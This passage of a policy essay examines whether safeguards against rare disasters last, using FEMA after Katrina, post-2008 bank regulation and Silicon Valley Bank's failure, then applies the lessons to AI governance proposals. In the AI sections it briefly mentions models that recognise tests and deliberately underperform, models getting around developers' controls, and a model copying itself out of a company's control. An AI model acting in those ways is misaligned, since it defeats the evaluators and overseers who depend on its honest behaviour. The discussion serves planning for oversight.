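The Army Corps of Engineers had designed the city's main flood defences, and walls along two drainage canals gave way before the water reached the height they were meant to withstand. These faults were older than the Department of Homeland Security, so the department's focus on counterterrorism does not explain why the city flooded. The Senate committee thought the planning failures would have mattered far less if the levees had held.

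FEMA's routine work had also left it poorly prepared for a catastrophe. It had managed most of the 243 major disasters declared since January 2001 well enough, but that mainly meant helping people recover. Scott Wells, one of its coordinators in Louisiana, said that only 8% of its reservists were assigned to emergency response. Many of the others were retirees who could not work 18-hour days and sleep on concrete. The Senate committee found that FEMA had never been able to respond to a true catastrophe, even when it was an independent agency. Without the war on terrorism, FEMA would probably have had better teams and closer ties to the states in 2005, but it would still have been too small for Katrina.

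### The 2006 reform and after

The Senate committee wanted to abolish FEMA and build a stronger agency inside Homeland Security. It proposed that the new agency plan for "all-hazards plus" by building the capabilities every disaster requires and then adding those needed for only one kind, such as water rescue or decontamination after a radiological attack.

Congress kept FEMA but adopted much of the rest in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act returned most preparedness work to the agency and limited the secretary's power to remove it again. It required FEMA's administrator to have emergency management experience and let the administrator advise the president directly. It also let the agency send help before a state asked for it.

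It used that power in October 2012 to put hundreds of staff and large stocks of supplies in place before Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey. The response was much faster than in 2005, though both states also had more capable governments and more money than Louisiana.

Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, was a harder test. Other natural disasters, not terrorism, had used up the capacity FEMA needed. The agency had already sent many of its people to Texas and Florida and most of the supplies in its Caribbean warehouse to victims of Hurricane Irma. Congressional auditors found that more than half of the staff it had deployed that October were not fully qualified for the jobs they were doing. Puerto Rico's government accepted an estimate of 2,975 deaths.

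President Trump set up a council in January 2025 to review FEMA. In May, the administration dismissed the agency's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, a day after he told Congress that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public interest. His successor, David Richardson, had no background in managing disasters. The 2006 act requires a permanent administrator to have such experience, but the administration avoided the requirement by appointing temporary leaders. In June, Trump said he wanted to start phasing out the agency after that year's hurricane season.

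In August 2025 more than 180 current and former FEMA employees warned Congress that the government was undoing the reforms that followed Katrina. That summer the Department of Homeland Security had reassigned some FEMA staff to another of its priorities, helping Immigration and Customs Enforcement hire officers. In January 2026 FEMA began letting some on-call disaster workers' contracts expire, then paused as a large winter storm approached.

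## Do safeguards against rare disasters last once they are created?

A safeguard against a rare disaster has to last through long periods when nobody can see it working. Congress strengthened FEMA a year after Hurricane Katrina, and less than twenty years later a president wanted to phase it out.

Suppose the invented industry with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a large event adopts a rule that would prevent the event completely. Legislators have a 5% chance of repealing the rule in any year, and they never bring it back. If *p* is the yearly chance of the event and *q* the yearly chance of repeal, the probability that the rule is still in force when the event would have happened is roughly *p*/(*p* + *q*), or 0.005 ÷ 0.055, which is about 9%. Cutting the chance of repeal to 1% a year raises this to about 33%. A permanent rule that prevented the event only half the time would still be more likely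 to prevent it than either of these.

### When disasters lead to reform

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, symbol or personal experience that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or a sign of harm to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will attract.

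The results vary widely. According to Birkland, outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, which produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The accident at Three Mile Island did less visible damage, and nuclear power already divided politicians, so it had less concrete results. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did change some of its own rules.)

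Public alarm fades while the costs of reform become clearer, so reformers have to act quickly and opponents gain from delay. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called his earlier theory "at best incomplete". He now thinks that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create a policy by itself.

DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, add that many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes. They also argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it developed over months and experts had expected a pandemic. If they are right, a danger that builds up gradually may never give reformers the kind of opening that the Exxon Valdez spill did.

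*Policy Shock* (2017) compares ten cases of regulatory change after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Responses ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note that some reforms need no crisis, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990. They also suggest that Hurricane Katrina may have produced no significant regulatory change, which is defensible only if reorganising FEMA doesn't count. Because they chose cases in which reform typically followed, the book is better evidence of what kinds of reform crises produce than of how often crises lead to reform.

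The book also recommends standing agencies of expert investigators, so that a government is ready to learn from a crisis when it comes. The Chemical Safety Board is one such agency, and its struggle for funding suggests that they need protection too.

### What governments built after 2008

Before 2008, no American or British regulator had clear responsibility for the stability of the whole financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the Treasury secretary and the heads of the financial regulators look for dangers to the system. Britain replaced the Financial Services Authority in 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, took over the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over the treatment of customers. The supervisors responsible for a bank's survival therefore no longer had to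 handle mis-selling as well. A new Financial Policy Committee at the Bank became responsible for macroprudential policy, which aims to limit risks to the financial system as a whole.

Regulators also made banks hold more capital. Under an international agreement, national authorities can require an extra "countercyclical" buffer in a boom and release it in a downturn, much as Borio had proposed. Britain released its buffer when the pandemic began in March 2020. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had never raised its buffer above zero when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

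Stress tests let supervisors estimate the damage from a disaster that has not happened. They describe a severe recession and estimate how much each large bank would lose. Suppose a bank's capital is 12% of its risk-weighted assets and would fall to 7% in the test. The bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum, but the Federal Reserve would require it to hold that minimum plus the 5 points it would lose, or 9.5% in all, before adding an allowance for dividends. Inspectors can check this target in years without a crisis, as they can with the Dutch standard for dikes. The test also has the same weakness as a nuclear design basis, because a bank can pass it and still fail in a crisis that the scenario left out.

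Some of these safeguards soon weakened. The new American council could put large financial companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision, and by the end of 2014 it had chosen four, including AIG. One got its designation overturned in court, another left the list after shrinking, and the council removed AIG and the fourth company. By October 2018 the list was empty, though the council could still add to it. In Britain, a 2023 law gave both new regulators a secondary objective of supporting growth and competitiveness, similar to the duty that had encouraged light supervision before 2008.

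### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited money from investors, and it put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year falls from $100 to about $80 when new bonds pay 4%.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in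 2008.

The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, and its own review of the failure shows how slowly it acted:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 onwards | The bank repeatedly breaches its own limits on interest-rate risk, but supervisors keep rating its handling of that risk satisfactory |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about how it manages liquidity, but still rate its liquidity satisfactory |
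| May 2022 | They issue three findings about governance and risk management |
| August 2022 | They downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They formally tell it that its interest-rate models are unreliable |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails before they deliver an agreement that took more than seven months to draft |

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks, and only four about consumer protection. These counts don't measure how supervisors spent their time, but they give no sign that conduct work had crowded out work on soundness, as it partly did at the Financial Services Authority. Supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and had the authority to demand changes. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which broke a regulation,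 but supervisors treated the shortfall as "operational" instead of requiring immediate action.

The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also changes in policy. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own decisions raised the asset threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed it at this bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Supervisory staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Under the old rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to address the shortfall.

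American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes the emphasis on the 2018 changes and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Both explanations can be true, because rising rates hurt many banks and the weaker rules left this one more exposed. The review's conclusions also suited Michael Barr, who led it as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and favoured stricter rules than his predecessor had.

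Silicon Valley Bank would have faced its first stress test in 2024, but an earlier one might not have helped much. The main scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession with falling interest rates, and rates rose instead. Rosengren and Comati, in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, see a deeper problem in American supervision, which encourages firm action once a bank has lost money but not when it first takes the risk.

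### Was the failure orderly?

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech (2026) contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the "comparatively orderly" treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, which followed procedures prepared in advance. The Federal Reserve, however, called the failure disorderly in its review, and Thomas Hoenig, a former vice-chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), called it a "chaotic resolution at best" (quoted in *Lessons on bank resolution, from Silicon Valley to Zurich*).

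The Dodd-Frank Act required large financial firms to write "living wills" explaining how they could fail safely. It also gave the FDIC power to wind up a failing parent company. *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* (Zhang, 2025) points out that regulators used neither tool when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Instead, they guaranteed all the bank's deposits and opened a new emergency lending programme. A week later, Switzerland set aside its plan for Credit Suisse and arranged a merger with UBS.

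Zhang gives two reasons. A plan for one failing bank does not calm depositors at other banks, and officials don't want to use an untested tool during a panic. He proposes letting regulators use the tools on somewhat smaller firms, so that they can practise when less is at stake.

Paech is still right that officials had more to work with than in 2008. The FDIC had closed hundreds of ordinary banks since then, and it reopened this one under its own control the following Monday. The guarantee relied on an exception to the normal rules that Congress created in 1991. The most useful preparation came from closing ordinary banks and from the 1991 law, which supports the view that routine regulation builds capacity for emergencies.

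British officials did use their post-crisis powers. The Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 in a single weekend. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, recalled that by early 2021 the Bank had not used such powers for almost nine years. The powers still worked after long disuse, though the subsidiary was small and had a willing buyer.

### The Federal Reserve's new principles

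Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025. That October, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation". It published these new principles in November. In Bloomberg Law's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025), Bowman says the change sharpens supervision and does not narrow it.

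This is a version of the crowding-out argument in which paperwork is the distraction, and the case of Silicon Valley Bank gives it some support. The agreement that supervisors spent seven months drafting covered governance, information technology, outside suppliers and internal audit as well as liquidity. It did not list interest-rate risk separately, though that risk caused much of the damage.

Barr, who remained a Federal Reserve governor, objected that weaker supervision would make it "harder for examiners to act before it is too late". Rugaber and Sweet (2025), in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision*, report that he also criticised Bowman's move to cut the supervisory staff by about 30%, mostly by not replacing people who left. The bank lobby welcomed the principles, possibly for sound reasons, but banks also save money when examiners ask for less.

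The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a distraction. Managers at Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in their models when the results looked bad. An examiner who objected would have been criticising a process while the bank was still profitable. Good processes can be leading indicators, like completed repairs at a refinery, but they can also turn into box-ticking. An examiner who must first show that a weakness is likely to do serious financial harm may wait for losses, as Rosengren and Comati say American supervisors already do.

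### Results by 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open safety finding. Examiners closed or downgraded those that did not fit the new principles. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (June 2026) shows that the number of findings at banks with less than $100 billion of assets had fallen by the end of 2025 to roughly its level before the 2023 bank failures. The number also fell at large banks in the second half of 2025. The share of large banks rated "well-managed" rose in January 2026, when a new definition of the term took effect.

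These figures show that supervision changed, but not whether banks became safer. Fewer findings may mean fewer problems or just less reporting of them, as with injury counts at a refinery.

The financial figures are more reassuring. More than 99% of banks were well capitalised at the end of 2025, and banks' unrealised losses on one large class of bonds were less than a third of their 2022 peak. But part of that recovery came from the bond market, and Silicon Valley Bank also had a satisfactory capital rating before it failed.

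Not every change has loosened the rules. In March 2026 regulators proposed revising capital requirements for banks of all sizes. After a transition period, one proposal would make certain large banks count unrealised gains and losses on some securities in their capital. If that rule had applied to Silicon Valley Bank in December 2022, the bank's reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower.

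*The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a July report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, gives each side some support. The old system was slow, as its critics said. Auditors looked at six findings from reviews that compared several banks. In five cases, supervisors took several months to confirm that a bank had fixed the problem, usually because they waited for the next annual review.

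Under the new approach, examiners generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless they have rated those auditors unsatisfactory. But examiners review the auditors only about once every three years, and the inspector general suggested more frequent reviews. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, internal audit was one of the weaknesses that supervisors were trying to correct there.

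### What helps a safeguard last

Bank capital has lasted better than close supervision. Once raised, it absorbs losses even if examiners have stopped paying attention. Regulators can still lower the requirement, but they usually have to propose the change publicly and invite comments. Supervision can weaken without any such decision. In the case of Silicon Valley Bank, supervisory staff described a change in culture that no formal policy had required.

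Safeguards also last better when they are used regularly. The FDIC's methods for closing banks were ready in 2023 because staff had used them many times, while the living wills went unused. Paech adds that the reforms worked, where they did, because governments were willing to pay for them, and a budget has to be renewed long after the crisis that justified it.

A separate agency with its own mission is not necessarily more likely to last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to focus on how customers are treated. Rugaber and Sweet report that it had effectively stopped operating by November 2025. A single mission makes it easier to see who is responsible for a danger, but it also makes the agency easier for opponents to target.

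The new principles will restore attention to rare failures only if they free more of examiners' time than staff cuts take away. Suppose 100 bank examiners spend 40% of their time on paperwork and the rest on serious financial risks, the equivalent of 60 people. After a 30% staff cut, 70 examiners remain. If they drop the paperwork entirely, the equivalent of 70 people work on serious risks, but if they drop only half of it, only 50 do. The Federal Reserve could settle much of the argument by publishing how many hours its examiners spend on interest-rate and liquidity risk, and how often they downgrade a bank before it loses money.

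## What the cases suggest for AI policy

No single body governs AI, and most bodies that govern part of it also have other responsibilities. The EU's AI Act covers many everyday uses, but some of its duties address catastrophe. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test their resistance to attack and report serious incidents. According to Paech, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the Act's toughest duties on "high-risk" systems, some until 2028. "High-risk" mostly refers to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay affects routine harms more than catastrophes.

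US states have written some of the country's main AI rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare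 (October 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models, but the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot require companies to report incidents (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

### Six design choices

The historical cases support six choices that legislators could make about such bodies.

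| Design choice | Case behind it | View that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for catastrophic risk | NASA's asteroid search became better coordinated once it had its own office | Agency design |
| Protected staff and money | RBS's few supervisors also had to check how it treated customers | Crowding out |
| Indicators specific to catastrophe | Injuries at Texas City fell while leaks rose | Crowding out and agency design |
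| Near-miss reporting | Airlines reduced false ground alarms without waiting for a crash | Routine capacity |
| Authority outside the regulated perimeter | State insurance regulators could not oversee AIG's swaps | Agency design and politics |
| Plans made before the crisis | Nigeria used its polio emergency centre as the model for an Ebola centre | Routine capacity |

None of these requires a separate agency. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) proposes as owner the White House office that reviews regulations, which is not itself a regulator. The office would convene a working group, and every agency would submit a plan for finding the catastrophic risks within its mandate. The group would recommend reforms within 300 days. At present the office mostly reacts to rules that agencies propose, so it has little influence over a danger that no agency has proposed a rule for. Livermore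 adds that the office is already short of staff and would need more money for the job. Any owner would need enough staff and money, and NASA's planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant in 2025.

A legislature could fund a minimum number of catastrophe specialists at an AI authority and require its head to report whenever she lends them to other work. A complete ban on lending would go too far, since being able to move staff quickly from one disease to another helped Nigeria stop Ebola.

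An authority that judged itself by the number of complaints it resolved and hiring systems it got corrected could have an excellent record while the risk of catastrophe rose. Better indicators might include how often models get around their developers' controls, how many models outsiders test before the developer starts using them, and how long a developer takes to shut a model down in a drill. Companies may not report their failures to a body that can fine them. American pilots report theirs to NASA, which cannot punish them, and AI developers could report to a similar third party. Experts disagree about whether small AI failures resemble large ones.

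The scope of regulation matters because developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else does. Mehta notes that tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside formal regulation. California's law is a partial exception because it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Paech describes a related gap in finance, where many firms depend on a few suppliers of AI models and computing that are outside financial regulators' authority. He would apply rules based on an activity's function and risks, regardless of its legal form, so that regulators could close such gaps without new legislation. Wider authority would not be enough by itself. AIG's thrift regulator had accepted responsibility for the whole group but still delayed a closer review of the swaps.

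### Measuring an agency's attention

It is hard to tell from published rules whether an agency neglects catastrophes. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched US federal agencies for cases that AI policymakers could learn from. They scored agencies on the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, their fines on large companies, and how often their rules mentioned risk assessment and uncertainty analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, with nearly twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve.

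They also tried to measure attention to tail risks by counting phrases such as "black swan" and "catastrophic risk". But the experts who checked the list agreed on only 46% of the phrases, probably no better than chance, so the researchers discarded the results. Of the five specialists in regulation they interviewed, two said that no agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risks, and two named the Environmental Protection Agency as one that does.

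The researchers stress that their ranking identifies cases to study and does not show which regulators are good. This caution is justified, since the Federal Reserve came second despite its record before 2008. The choice of search terms probably helped it. The risk assessment terms included "risk-weighted", a standard expression in bank capital rules, and the Federal Reserve's rules contained 1,165 matches, compared with 409 in the Environmental Protection Agency's. A federal rule on train horns at level crossings also ranked among the top regulations.

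An agency's internal records are a better source. Suppose auditors repeat the FSA's count at an invented AI authority that deals with biased hiring software, deepfakes, privacy and frontier AI:

| One year at the authority | Total | About catastrophic risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major topics at the board | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Staff | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Findings against companies | 250 | 5 | 2% |

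These figures would be good evidence that the authority's leaders gave catastrophe little formal attention. They would not show that 5% was too little, because overseeing a handful of frontier developers may take less work than overseeing thousands of employers. They also would not show how well the board used its time. For example, the FSA's risk committee discussed American sub-prime mortgages in April 2007 and still underestimated them.

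The number of findings is the hardest figure to interpret. A low number might mean that inspectors rarely looked, or that they looked hard and found little wrong. Most of the open findings at Silicon Valley Bank concerned safety and soundness, so its supervisors would have seemed to have the right priorities if judged by a count, but the bank still failed.

The table also leaves out other staff who could help in an emergency. If 60 of the other employees are engineers who test ordinary products, the authority could assign 78 people to an emergency instead of 18. Moving the 18 specialists into their own agency would raise the share of staff working on catastrophe from 6% to 100% without adding any hours of work, and the specialists might lose the engineers' help. Auditors comparing broad and narrow agencies should therefore count the hours spent on catastrophe rather than the percentage of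 staff assigned to it.

Several years of records would be more useful than one. If the number of catastrophe specialists fell from 18 to nine after the legislature told the authority to police deepfakes in schools and gave it no extra money, crowding out would be the obvious explanation. If the number had been 18 all along, the leaders' beliefs or political pressure would be more likely reasons for the neglect.

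### Public concern and official attention

Some critics worry about crowding out in the other direction, arguing that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

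The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

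This is decent evidence against a strong distraction effect on public opinion, at least right after people read a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about regulators, because an agency has to divide its inspectors' time between the two kinds of risk, whereas participants could rate both ten out of ten.

Agencies also answer to people other than the public. Livermore explains that courts, Congress and the White House have the most influence over what American agencies work on. Congress sets their budgets, the president appoints their leaders, and judges can strike down their rules. Outsiders can petition for a new rule and sue if the agency refuses. Such a lawsuit led the Supreme Court to decide in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. Agencies also face what Livermore calls "an often-steady stream of small-scale emergencies".

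An AI authority with a legal deadline for answering complaints about hiring software will therefore probably answer them before working on catastrophic risks, even when the public and its own staff worry more about catastrophe. Campaigners who want it to prioritize catastrophic risks may achieve more by seeking a legal deadline for that work than by raising public concern.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

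Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, look for lessons in the financial crisis and the later growth of digital finance. Using 18 case studies, they identify six challenges:

- Regulators know less than the firms they oversee.
- They may not recognise a risk to the whole system.
- Their rules have to keep up with new products.
- The timing of their intervention shapes what they can change later.
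- Their rules have to work in practice.
- Countries have to coordinate.

Timing matters too, in addition to the six design choices. Paech's example is the EU's decision to exempt AI systems already in use before its new deadlines. The longer the delay, the more systems escape the rules, and the harder it becomes to change practices that developed without them. He also argues that bank regulators could at least agree on stability as a goal after 2008, whereas digital regulators have to balance privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Biber would expect an agency with so many goals to neglect whichever was hardest to measure.

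Paech and Cohen conclude that governments will have to spend on the scale of the reforms after 2008. Governments have not yet spent that much. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, put the money for implementing and enforcing the EU's AI Act at €1 billion, and the British institute's initial funding at £100 million over two years. More money would help only if regulators also asked the right questions, since extra inspectors checking RBS against the old capital rules would not have saved it.

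Mehta makes a much more specific proposal, modelled on macroprudential policy, to catch dangers building up across several AI companies. Its first part is a system through which company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. A government coordinator would pass each report to specialists who already had a plan for responding. If the same trick defeated the safeguards of two companies' models, the coordinator could notice a pattern that neither company could see alone. After Davis-Besse, by contrast, neither the manufacturer nor anyone else warned other plants.

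The second part would require more safeguards for more dangerous models, much as banks need more capital for riskier loans. Mehta measures the damage a model could do as

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the computing power that went into training it, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is how many people and systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 set by the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. A model with *C* = 100, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.25 scores 20. If its developer connects it to twice as many systems, the score rises to 40, and the developer might have to pay for another independent audit or release the model more slowly.

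A separate score for testing multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and another for access, then adds the results. Suppose a company's own staff spend 1,000 hours with full access but have an independence weight of 0.3. They add 300 to the score. Fully independent testers who spend 1,000 hours using only the public version, with Mehta's suggested access weight of 0.2, add 200. With full access they would add 1,000, so companies would have a reason to give outsiders more access. But hours measure effort, and logging them could become another kind of paperwork. Mehta's third score, for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, is closer to what matters, though some models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform on them.

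The formula for compute at risk is flawed because it measures autonomy against a standard that rises with the industry. If every company's models become twice as autonomous in a year, each company's *A* stays the same. Unless computing power or reach also grows, the industry total stays flat while the danger rises, and a macroprudential measure should catch that kind of change. Mehta would also track benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might reveal it, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

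Companies would also try to lower their scores. Banks did this with their own risk models, and regulators responded by setting a floor on the results. If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at £60 billion and the standard method gives £100 billion, the bank will have to use at least £72.5 billion once the floor is fully phased in. Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, with companies publishing both their own figure and the standard one.

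The required safeguards would increase when AI capabilities advanced quickly and decrease when progress slowed. The coordinator would have to explain its decisions publicly but could choose not to act. The Federal Reserve had similar discretion over its countercyclical buffer and had never raised it above zero by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed. It might work better if the safeguards increased automatically and the coordinator had to justify cancelling an increase.

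Mehta takes seriously the risk that a government could abuse the system, for example by using safety reports to pressure companies it disliked. One proposed remedy is a sunset clause, under which the system would end unless legislators renewed it. This would protect against abuse but make the system less durable, because opponents could end it by blocking renewal. A reasonable compromise would be to review the coordinator's powers regularly but let the reporting system continue by default.

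All this would start as a voluntary pilot, because no American agency has the authority to require it. Mehta accepts that the measurements do not exist yet and that bank regulation is an imperfect model for AI. The reporting system looks more useful in the near term than the scores, because it could help even if nobody agreed on how to calculate a model's autonomy.

### Planning for failure

Even people who work on catastrophic risk can neglect part of the work. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and pay little attention to how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, Mengesha finds no explicit procedures in current policies for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further, so the people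 involved might discuss such a case for the first time during the emergency.

The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority, which would publish scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For example, two companies might both rely on the same cloud provider to shut down a model, while the provider waits for a government order. Each participant would also know what to expect from the others. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know how close disaster was, even though they wanted to cooperate.

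The Hurricane Pam exercise shows the danger of making plans without the resources to carry them out. A year before Katrina, officials had identified many of the problems it would cause, but FEMA still took two days to ask for buses. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they could not carry out, and suggests that they post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised. Regular drills would help too. Another suggested incentive, lighter regulation for companies with good plans, is riskier. It resembles the FSA's "regulatory dividend", which reduced scrutiny of RBS because the bank seemed well run.

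Wilkinson and colleagues at the think tank Chatham House expect that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, agreeing on conditions that would trigger emergency powers, and giving the testing institutes a formal role in a crisis. They cite a draft amendment on refrigerant gases that was ready for years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase them down. That agreement did not follow a sudden disaster, though, so it is better evidence that a draft can stay usable for years than that countries would adopt one after a crisis.

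Their main evidence comes from three emergencies, including the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They argue that governments cooperated in 2008 because every major economy was suffering, experts understood the cause, the necessary institutions existed and a few officials could act quickly. During COVID-19, countries disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most.

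The third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, is closer to a plausible AI incident. In one day, malicious software that locked files and demanded payment infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response with private companies, largely through informal contacts, and the government later centralised how it handles cyber emergencies. International rules changed little, because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan.

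WannaCry also suggests that an AI crisis team could stay ready by handling smaller AI failures every month. It would learn whom to call, which companies answered and whether their shutdown procedures worked. An AI institute that had emergency powers only for a catastrophe might never practise using them, as happened with American banks' living wills.

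## Which differences limit the lessons for frontier AI?

AI differs from banks, reactors and epidemics in ways that may make lessons from them useless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI and found that many list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software that people can copy, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Nothing like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments that they face a common danger from AI.

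Hatz still thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful, because it can supply concepts and warnings even if the two aren't very similar. One proposal, adapted from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, is that rival states would hold back from a race to superintelligence if each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The history of nuclear diplomacy also offers a warning. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected this as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same objection, despite the technical differences.

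A difference between AI and a historical case limits a lesson only if the lesson depends on it. For example, AI regulators could copy a nuclear inspectorate's methods only if AI can be inspected in the same way, but a warning about overloaded boards applies to any AI regulator that has a board.

### Is there enough regulation to crowd anything out?

The Financial Services Authority had legal powers over thousands of firms, whereas much of AI policy is still debate, voluntary commitments and new offices. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people just before its powers began. If hardly anyone is enforcing rules on biased hiring software, that work cannot have taken many staff away from frontier AI.

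This objection was stronger before 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, fine developers and order them to withdraw a model, according to Gao's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

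Routine work came with these powers. Anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the developer's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. Complaints can crowd out other work more easily when the staff is small. Suppose a unit of 36 people had to handle 300 complaints a year, each taking one person two weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, the complaints would occupy about 13 people (600 ÷ 46), more than a third of the unit but only about 0.4% of an agency of 3,000.

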